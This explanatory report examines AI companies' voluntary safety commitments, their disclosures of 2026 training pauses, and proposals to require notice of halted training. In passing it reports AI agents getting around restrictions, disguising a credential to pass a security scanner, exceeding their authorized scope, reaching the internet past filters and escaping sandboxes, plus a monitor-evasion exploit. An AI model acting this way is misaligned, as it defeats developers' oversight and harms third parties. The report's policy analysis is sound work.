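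Mowshowitz approves of OpenAI's choice of Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. But he argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, and he worries that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning that earlier pledge. The omission matters because the accord is much weaker, and a company that replaces a specific promise with a vague one can say it has kept its word.

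Independence is also a problem, since the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine. METR separately proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would be especially useful for learning why a run stopped, because the official reason may be vaguer than the engineers' own account.

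### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

The most detailed study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. They scored 16 signatories against a rubric based on the eight commitments, using the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

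The method can't distinguish a company that leaves its weights unprotected from one that protects them well but publishes nothing. Security teams may have good reasons not to disclose their measures, so some of the zeros probably reflect secrecy rather than neglect. But the 2023 commitments had no other means of verification, so outsiders, like the researchers, could judge whether a company had kept its promise only from what it published.

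By late 2025, ten months after the Paris summit, 12 of the 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, scored those 12 documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a capability threshold at which the company would pause development. Setting such a threshold is close to the central promise made in Seoul. The criteria were demanding, and no signatory had promised to meet those industries' standards, so the low scores matter less than the missing thresholds.

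Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them and that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute only after the release. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publication, so both sides could cite it in their favor.

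Anthropic's new policy of pausing only when it has a significant lead may conflict with the Seoul commitment, which has no exception for competition. If a future model exceeded a threshold and no safeguard could bring the risk down, the commitment would require Anthropic to stop even if a competitor were ahead. Anthropic could reply that each company defines for itself which risks are intolerable, and that a risk is more tolerable when a rival is about to create it anyway. But the threshold would then move whenever a competitor caught up, which seems to defeat the purpose of setting it in advance. The summit created no body to settle such a dispute.

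### The case for and against relying on promises

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. The companies signed the accord less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, whereas California took a year to replace the vetoed SB 1047 with a weaker law. Commitments can also cover companies that no single legislature can regulate, as they did in Seoul. When the first commitments appeared, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security thought that securing them from the frontier companies was a meaningful development (CNAS (2023)). The same collection of comments included a request for a way for companies to prove they were complying.

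The best argument for such promises is probably that earlier ones, for public reports in 2023 and safety frameworks in 2024, became legal duties in California and the EU. Legislators found it easier to require documents that the largest companies were already writing. Embedded evaluators could also become a legal requirement, since companies and evaluators are now working out in practice what outsiders need to see and which redactions are reasonable. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

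Critics answer that a voluntary promise can also delay a law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that the accord doesn't support legislation now, and Trump described it as "self-policing". In October he also created a group of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. A legislator who opposes stricter rules can cite the accord and the group as reasons to wait. The former CFIUS official mainly objects that the accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. A promise to stop requires almost no sacrifice until the company has a model it wants to keep training, and by then reinterpreting the promise may be worth billions of dollars.

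The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which may include a company that publicly claims to follow a commitment while ignoring it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests partly on a similar theory about safety promises. But this legal risk gives companies another reason to write "should" instead of "will", and it does little when a commitment never required them to disclose a pause.

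Antitrust law may discourage the most useful kind of disclosure, in which companies warn each other of dangers. Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If OpenAI privately told Anthropic and Google that it had stopped a training run because the model was evading its monitors, the warning could prevent an accident at either company, but a plaintiff could also present it as a signal that the others can safely slow down too. A company's lawyer would probably prefer to describe the danger to a government agency and let the agency warn the rivals, but neither the accord nor the June order sets up a channel for that.

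## What developers disclosed about the pauses of 2026

No law or pledge in force in 2026 explicitly required developers to announce a pause, but outsiders learned of at least eleven that year. The companies disclosed most of these themselves, often weeks after the decision and sometimes after the pause had ended. A newspaper revealed one. Anthropic told prospective shareholders about a training delay five weeks before its chief executive wrote publicly about one.

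### What stopped, and when the public found out

In the first pause of the year, Anthropic held back the release of its Mythos model from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blogger's critique of the company on techtrenches.dev, quotes Dario Amodei as writing in October that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In April the company ruled out a general release because of the model's skill at hacking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. In June it released Fable 5, which builds on Mythos, with filters so strict that the question "What is protein?" initially triggered them.

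Anthropic's next pause followed the break-ins at real organizations during its tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the sets of tasks a model trains on). In the week of 18 August, Anthropic had said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both statements can be true, since a company can drop its riskiest training tasks and keep its overall pace, but the earlier one gave readers no reason to expect the later one.

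Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disclosed in mid-September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, but it is unclear whether safety was a reason. Companies also drop models over disappointing results, and the rules don't require them to give the reason.

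| What stopped | When | When and how the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to June | April, from Anthropic | Up to three months |
| OpenAI: staff use of a long-horizon model | Undated; over several weeks before 20 July | 20 July, company post | Several weeks at least |
| OpenAI: Astra work below a new security standard | From 7 August | 7 August, company statement | None |
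| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, starting between 21 July and 4 August | 18 August, company post | 14 to 28 days |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August | 18 August, same post | Unknown |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | From July | 31 August, company post | At least 31 days |
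| Meta: launch of a Muse model | Undated | 15 September, Zuckerberg | Unknown |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 25 September, company statement | 5 days |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Undated | 28 September, *Wall Street Journal* | Unknown |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January | 26 October, share filing (probably the same delay); 30 November, essay | At least 35 days before the essay, if both describe one delay |
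| Anthropic: general release of some models, and some internal launches | Undated | 30 November, essay | Unknown |

OpenAI gave no start date for the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, so the date range in the table is an inference. The company linked the pause partly to the Hugging Face attack, and it announced its role in that attack on 21 July. By 18 August, it was describing the pause in the past tense.

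Only two delays can be determined to the day, those for the Astra work in August and the September pause. OpenAI disclosed both pauses while they were still in effect. If a company describes a pause only after it ends, other laboratories can still learn from the account, but nobody can question whether the company is ready to restart before it does.

### OpenAI's two summer posts

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, explains in detail why the company had withdrawn a model from its own staff. The model could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around, and in one case it disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. After withdrawing the model, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over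 long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can interrupt it. It then replayed some of the earlier situations, found that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and restored limited access.

OpenAI explained its reasoning from the failure to the repair and even listed some minor misbehavior that the monitor had missed. But "considerably more" could mean a rise from 30% to 60% or from 80% to 99%, and the post doesn't include the number of situations replayed. OpenAI also left out the date and length of the pause, who decided to end it, and the model's name. It identified the model only as the one that had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

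This pause comes closest of any that year to what California's reporting rules cover. The model got around its developer's controls during ordinary internal use, which resembles the fourth kind of critical safety incident in SB 53. However, OpenAI reports that the model openly told its user what it was doing, and a lawyer could argue that fooling a scanner, as the model did, isn't the same as deceiving the developer. The state would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The rule requiring quarterly summaries of internal use fits better. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of letting staff use this model, it owed OES a summary, so California officials may have known about the danger before the public did.

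The post of 18 August covers more activities in less detail. Straight after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the affected work case by case. A "significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting for better security when OpenAI wrote the post. The company also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools. This is probably the most useful disclosure in the post for rival laboratories, which can check for the same gap.

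OpenAI was less clear about why it had paused. The post cites both the attack and the early signs about Astra, but company representatives told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The reason matters because the *Preparedness Framework* has a rule on halting development at the Critical level. OpenAI may have been keeping an earlier promise if Astra's test results caused the pause, but it was making a new decision if the attack did. OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold, which left the question open until it made the designation on 1 September.

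OpenAI stressed in a newsletter that it had not paused research or customer products, The Next Web reported. Its largest planned run would wait until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. The company set no public standard for that evidence and restarted the run ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra*.

### September: a pause after an incident

Published accounts disagree about when OpenAI's September pause began and what caused it. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story carried by KQED, says OpenAI decided to pause on Friday 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. News agency reports in EdexLive and in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* date the trigger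 to 2 September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's September report, dates the trigger to 20 September and adds that the agent had bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

OpenAI's count supports 20 September as the start date. The company resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to its statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The "September 2" in the agency copy may be "September 20" with a digit missing. The 25 September date probably marks a second step, because OpenAI announced then that it would pause "all other" training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The word "other" implies that it had already stopped the run in which the incident occurred.

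The discrepancy matters because OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. If the incident had happened on 2 September, the company would have gone ahead with its biggest release of the year and waited more than two weeks before stopping any training.

When it announced the pause, OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. On 23 October, three weeks after restarting, it explained how it had become confident. It had set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and engineers then fixed the flaws the agents had used. OpenAI also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access until its safeguards improve. It therefore restarted under tighter restrictions than before, which is easier to defend than claiming that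 the old arrangement had become safe.

Outsiders can check one part of this account, the agents' discovery of a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the Brotli project has published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions. OpenAI's main conclusion is much harder to check. It wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take some effort, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been very persistent. METR and Redwood Research had also found an exploit in their summer review that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified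 the repairs.

The public learned of the pause five days after it began and of the restart apparently 22 days after it happened. During those three weeks, competitors or officials who relied on OpenAI's last announcement would have thought that its most important training was still paused.

### November: a pause as a precaution

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is the clearest case of a pause not prompted by an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the key paragraph, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Anthropic therefore moved the start of pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei added that neither an incident nor a credible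 concern about one had caused the delay.

The announced dates fit a delay of anywhere from six weeks to 13 weeks, the latter if the start moved from 1 November to 31 January. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the delay will continue if Amodei isn't satisfied with progress by January, and smaller-scale research goes on in the meantime.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic says it is using the delay to move more than 100 employees, including some senior team leaders, to alignment, security and monitoring. It had already moved dozens of other technical employees to this work. The company also says it has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

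These figures measure effort rather than results, so an outsider can't tell how many of the 18,000 issues were serious or how many remain. The paragraph announcing the delay also doesn't define the "higher standard" the company must meet, so there is no test that would show in January whether Anthropic should start or keep waiting.

A commenter on the LessWrong post raised a more basic doubt, that the six-week gap might be part of the normal cycle. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its computing power for their later training anyway. A record of what the computers reserved for the November run did instead would settle this. The blogger at Techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, but still believes that Anthropic moved the start, because a false statement in a prospectus carries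 legal risk. METR may be able to see the schedule, since its staff work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators.

Amodei announced other pauses in the same essay, and press accounts differ about their scope. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and quotes Amodei on "costly delays" to both internal and customer launches. According to Business Today, the hold applies to some frontier models and lasts until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Business Today's narrower account fits the record better, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Neither account names the models on hold, so readers may not know whether Anthropic's next release was one of them.

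Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days after training a more capable model before using it for research on the capabilities of future models. This is a regular, limited pause in internal use. Alignment and security work is exempt, and the company itself decides which projects qualify.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a cancelled release that leaked

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' summary of the story. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior.

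This explanation identifies the type of danger but not its size. It leaves out how often GPT-6.1 exceeded its authority, and whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing less than four weeks earlier, did better on the same tests. Without those results, readers cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 was much worse than Astra or about the same. If it was much worse, OpenAI caught a real deterioration. If the two were about equal, OpenAI had raised its standard after Astra's release, and Astra's customers had good reason to ask why it was still on sale.

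Fifty days after the leak, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. The version number makes the model appear to be a successor to GPT-6.1, but readers can't tell from the number alone whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 or started again from an earlier checkpoint. To judge how much had improved, they would need the older model's test results alongside the new ones.

OpenAI had also resumed internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, three days after the leak. It is unclear whether these included GPT-6.1. If they did, OpenAI was internally using a model it considered too unreliable for its customers. California's summaries of internal use are supposed to alert officials to such situations.

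Leaks are a poor substitute for a disclosure rule. An employee who talks to a newspaper has no protection under SB 53, and a journalist who hears about a dangerous model may get the reason for the pause wrong or learn only part of it. Reporters also have far fewer chances to hear about a training run that a small team stops in its third week than about a planned public release, which involves many people, including marketing and sales staff.

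### Which disclosures did a rule require?

The table below matches each pause with the nearest applicable rule. Its last column is an inference from the rules and the published facts.

| Pause | Stated reason | Stated condition for resuming | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, general release | Hacking ability | Strong enough safeguards | Transparency report, due only at release |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, internal use | It kept getting around restrictions | Better tests and monitoring, already in place when OpenAI disclosed the pause | SB 53 summary of internal use, confidential; perhaps an incident report |
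| OpenAI's August pauses | The Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra might be Critical | Safer research systems; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Perhaps an incident report under the EU Code, sent to the AI Office |
| Anthropic's evaluations and training environments | Models had entered real organizations' systems | Unclear | Perhaps the same EU report; later, the registration statement |
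| Meta's Muse | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | None |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model reached the internet | Confidence in additional safeguards | Probably none |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, release | It exceeded its authority | None known | None directly; a near miss might require a new EU report on the released Astra |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A higher standard of security and alignment | The company's satisfaction with its progress | Registration statement, for the October disclosure only |
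| Anthropic's releases on hold | Misuse detection not yet good enough | A higher standard of misuse detection | Perhaps the registration statement, if the decision came before the listing |

Anthropic's share filing is the only public disclosure of these pauses that a rule may have required. According to NDTV, the filing mentioned both the delayed pretraining and the earlier halt to evaluations and training environments. If Anthropic had postponed its listing, as OpenAI did, it could lawfully have kept quiet about both. The other rules in the table lead to confidential reports or impose a duty only when the company releases the model.

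The stated conditions are also too vague for anyone to accuse a company of restarting too early. OpenAI needed "more evidence" in August and confidence in September, and Anthropic needs to be satisfied in January. A company could name a test in advance, for example that in 1,000 attempts no agent escapes the new research environment without the monitors detecting it. Readers would then know what the company had promised, even if they had to rely on the company to report the result.

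### What the announcements left out

OpenAI's two summer posts and Amodei's paragraph on the delay all omit the computing power involved, which makes it hard to judge how much the companies gave up. If the reinforcement learning that OpenAI stopped in the summer normally takes 10% of its computing power, a two-week pause would free the equivalent of 1.4 days of the company's total capacity. At 60%, it would free 8.4 days. The company could use the idle machines for other work, which would make the real loss smaller in either case.

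The documents also refer to the decision-maker only as "we". OpenAI's do not show whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the August pause, whether executives followed its advice in full, or whether the board committee played a part. Those details would show whether the procedure in the *Preparedness Framework* works under pressure. Similar details from Anthropic would show whether the February 2026 version of its policy played a part in the delay. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong post that predates the summer's pauses, describes a delay required under that policy as lasting until the company either has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk or has used up its lead. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary choice to meet a higher standard. If the policy did require it, the announcement would be far more alarming, because Anthropic would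 have been conceding that it lacked such an argument.

Some of these omissions are defensible. Training compute is among the industry's most closely guarded commercial facts, and an attacker could learn from exact test results which safeguards fail. Neither reason applies to the date of a pause that has ended or the name of the committee that ordered it.

### Are the announcements marketing?

Some critics think these announcements mainly advertise the models. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider argued, according to The Next Web, that OpenAI could tell the world its unreleased models were frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Techtrenches.dev describes a pattern dating back to 2019, in which a company calls its technology dangerous, asks for regulation and carries on. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models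 ten days before its shares began trading. The delay affected a training run that customers could not see, and the products that brought in revenue that quarter arrived on schedule.

The announcements give the critics some support. OpenAI's July post on unwanted behavior introduces the model by citing its mathematical achievement, and mentions that during one incident the model invented a training method that others then used to set records. But it is difficult to describe a dangerous ability without advertising it, and a company that wrote only "we found a problem" would be accused of hiding the facts.

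The usual reply is that pauses cost too much to be publicity stunts. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. One commenter on the LessWrong post cited the reassignment of researchers as evidence that more than a date had changed. Another thought a fake pause would sacrifice the company's reputation for very little gain, and a third expected an insider to expose it. SB 53 somewhat supports this last argument, because it would probably protect an employee who reported a sham delay to the Attorney General.

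The cost of a pause is good evidence of sincerity only when outsiders can see it. A real six-week delay costs a company money, but the company could publish the same essay about an invented one. The LessWrong post about Anthropic's policy describes a hypothetical pause that costs the company perhaps $2 billion a day in market value, which nobody would fake. In that scenario, the company's own researchers have concluded that its safeguards don't hold. Anthropic instead announced that nothing had gone wrong, and its shares rose that day, though the delay may still prove costly if a competitor overtakes it in the spring.

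The four months in which Anthropic held back Mythos are better evidence, because a finished model loses sales from the first day it stays off the market, but the motive is still hard to isolate. Amodei conceded that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of the company's costly choices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz responds to that exchange and sees no nefarious schemes, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of the choices, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

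The way several pauses came to light is hard to reconcile with the theory that they were marketing. A company that stopped work for publicity would announce it at once, but OpenAI waited weeks to describe the withdrawal of its long-horizon model, and the public learned of GPT-6.1 from a newspaper. The September pause revealed that a model had again reached the internet two months after the Hugging Face attack, which reflects poorly on the company's controls. A Google DeepMind employee who spoke to Dixit took the summer's events as a real warning to secure training environments, but still wanted governments to intervene because only the leading companies are in a position to slow down.

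The critics have a stronger case about which pauses companies publicize, and when. Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while implying that the industry had no need to slow down. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay that called for a slowdown and new laws. Five weeks earlier, the company had listed what was probably the same delay among the risks to its shareholders.

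## Proposals to require disclosure of halted training

Several developers used the attention from their 2026 pauses to ask for new laws. None of their main proposals would require a company to report that it had halted a training run. Some would give officials more information about models in training, which might help them notice a halt or work out the reason for it.

### What OpenAI asked of California

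On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. The Next Web reports that OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

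Because of the word "could", the definition might cover a failed attempt, such as when a company stops a run while its model is still trying passwords on another firm's server. But the definition protects only third parties. It would leave out a model that disables its own developer's monitoring, or one that turns out to know how to make a pathogen, though both are good reasons to halt a run. Even when an incident qualified, the developer would be reporting the model's conduct and might not have to mention that it had stopped training.

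Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings over SB 53, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Lawmakers had about a week to write a bill, because the legislative session ended on 31 August and a California bill must be in print for 72 hours before its final vote. No such amendment appears to have become law by 4 December. The new legislature convenes on 7 December, and a statute passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028.

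### Anthropic's framework and Amodei's principles

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation, mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue, which SB 53 largely exempts.

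The framework would require a system card at release and a public risk report at least every six months. The risk report is more useful for learning about pauses. It would cover the models a developer offers to customers and any "substantially riskier" ones it uses internally, and readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. If a company controlled a dangerous model by restricting it to a few testers, it would probably have to say so for the assessment to make sense. The company could leave out a training run that it stopped before anyone used the model.

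Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Anthropic's definition of these incidents is close to California's, except that a theft of model weights would count even if no one was hurt. The definition does not include halting training. An independent evaluator might still reveal a halt, since evaluators could question the company about its models and publish their findings, apart from confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

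In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further, proposing five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Mathur reports that the assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security. Serious incidents would become public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, whereas the June framework would have exempted incident reports from public records laws.

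The larger change since June concerns the power to stop a model. Anthropic's framework discussed ways to block or restrict deployment. Amodei would let authorities block training and internal use too, under clear procedures, if the risk to society were unacceptable. They could also do so if a model reached a given capability level without meeting the matching safety standards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A government that ordered a halt would need to give reasons that could survive a challenge. In the published accounts of the essay, a company that halted voluntarily would not have to tell anyone.

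If officials received a pre-training assessment in March and had heard nothing about internal use by December, they could at least ask what had happened to the model. The requirement would work less well for a run that never starts, because it is tied to the start of training. Anthropic's delay, announced in the same essay, might have produced no assessment until January.

Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. To enforce this, the agency would have to know when each such model finished training, even if the company never released it. The agency would not learn this way about models that developers abandoned during training.

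### OpenAI's proposals for shared limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different approach on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token, so a lower figure means better predictions. Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens (e^0.99), and the third model's to choosing among about 2.1.

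Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor models well enough. If the limit were 0.70, a developer whose training run had reached 0.71 would have to stop soon, and anyone who knew the rule would understand why. But they would not know the run had stopped unless someone published the score. Pachocki calls for shared transparency standards but does not propose that developers give notice when they halt training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no initial limit or date.

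The measure would also miss many important pauses. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Only one of the known pauses of 2026 was specifically about pretraining. The others mostly concerned reinforcement learning, tests, internal use or release, where a perplexity score would give little idea of what had gone wrong. Scores from different companies also may not be comparable, since each company tests on its own data.

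Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, and the limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the two executives name no verifier or penalty and give governments no specific role.

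OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that a laboratory that slows down on its own can't know whether others are doing the same. This is a good argument for requiring laboratories to disclose pauses, though OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion. A duty to report halts would give such a laboratory some of that information.

The table compares the proposals as the companies and press accounts describe them. Its last column is an inference.

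| Proposal | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Timing | What it would reveal about a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Conduct in training or testing that could breach a third party's security | Presumably OES | The incident | Unclear; SB 53 now allows 15 days | Perhaps the cause, but no notice |
| Anthropic, June | Release; six months passing; a critical safety incident | The public; an agency for incidents | Tests, safeguards and remaining risk | At release; every six months; within 15 days | Perhaps some reasons, if staff use the model |
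| Amodei, November | Start of training or internal use; release; a serious incident | Unclear for assessments; the public for incidents | Alignment, monitoring and security risks | Before training or use | Notice and reasons only if an authority orders the halt |
| Pachocki, November | An agreed limit on perplexity and other measures | Other developers, perhaps the public | Scores and safety arguments | By a model's first use | Neither, unless the new standards add it |
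| Altman and Brockman, November | A capability threshold | Unclear | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Before crossing | Neither |

Congress has not adopted any of these proposals. On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, opponents blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill on mandatory safety reviews. A mandatory review that began only when a model was ready for release would miss a halted run, as the voluntary federal review does. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill and could push one through after they take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a national law that includes a pause mechanism, which could mean a power to order pauses, a duty to report them, or both.

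### How drug trials and nuclear reactors report a stop

American law already makes some organizations explain why they stopped a risky activity. Sponsors must register most drug trials beyond the first phase, and many device trials, on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor operators to report certain shutdowns.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Content |
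|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials, 42 CFR Part 11 | The sponsor suspends, terminates or withdraws a registered trial | 30 days | New status and a brief reason for stopping |
| Reactors, 10 CFR 50.72 | The operator begins a shutdown that the plant's technical specifications require | Four hours | A notification to the NRC, usually by telephone |
| Reactors, 10 CFR 50.73 | The operator completes such a shutdown | 60 days | A written report on the cause, safety consequences and corrective actions |

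The registry's three categories would suit AI training quite well. A suspended trial may resume, like a halted run that may restart. A terminated trial won't resume, like an abandoned run. A withdrawn trial stopped before enrolling its first participant, like a run cancelled before it began. The sponsor must normally register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, so the public already knows the trial exists when it stops. AI developers have no such register, so the public may first learn of a run from the notice that it has halted.

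The reasons given on ClinicalTrials.gov for stopping a trial are short because the field holds only 250 characters. An entry such as "Sponsor decision" explains little, but even brief reasons can be useful when many are analyzed together. In a 2015 study of 905 terminated trials, Rebecca Williams and colleagues at the National Library of Medicine found that about two-thirds had ended for reasons unrelated to the data collected, often because too few patients enrolled, and about a fifth because of those data. Nobody can similarly calculate how often AI training is halted for each kind of reason.

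A separate Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule applies if a sponsor determines that an experimental drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk to participants. The sponsor must stop the trials concerned and notify the FDA, the ethics boards and every investigator who has taken part, so the warning reaches people who may be handling the same drug. An equivalent AI rule would require developers to warn everyone with access to the halted model, such as outside testers, and perhaps laboratories training similar models.

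The comparison with medicine fails in several places. Trial participants take a personal risk and have a strong claim to know what happened to the study, whereas a halted training run may not have affected anyone. Drug companies usually hold patents before they begin large trials, so they can disclose a good deal without letting competitors copy the product, but AI developers depend much more on secrecy. Explaining how a model escaped its test environment might also help someone do harm, which a short explanation of why a drug failed rarely does.

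The nuclear rule is better at separating important stops from ordinary ones. A plant's license includes technical specifications, which may require, for example, that the operator repair a failed emergency generator within 72 hours or begin shutting the plant down. The operator must report a shutdown required by these specifications, but not a planned shutdown for refueling. The written report must describe the failed part, how it failed, any human error and any similar past events, so a general explanation such as "operational reasons" would not be enough.

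The reporting rule for reactor shutdowns works because the NRC approves the limits that require a shutdown. AI developers set their own limits. If a law required notice only of halts that a developer's safety framework made compulsory, the company could avoid the duty by deleting the halting rule from its framework. Such a law also would not have covered Anthropic's voluntary delay. Shutting down a reactor removes most of the immediate danger, but halting a training run leaves a checkpoint that staff can still use and others can steal. A notice of halted training therefore has to include what the company is doing with the checkpoint.

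### Would a duty to report discourage pausing?

A duty to disclose halted training gives developers a reason not to halt it. Suppose two developers discover that their models are hiding actions from the monitors. The one that stops training must file a notice, which may lead to bad publicity, questions from investors and a lawsuit. The one that continues files nothing, so the public learns only about the problem at the company that behaved better.

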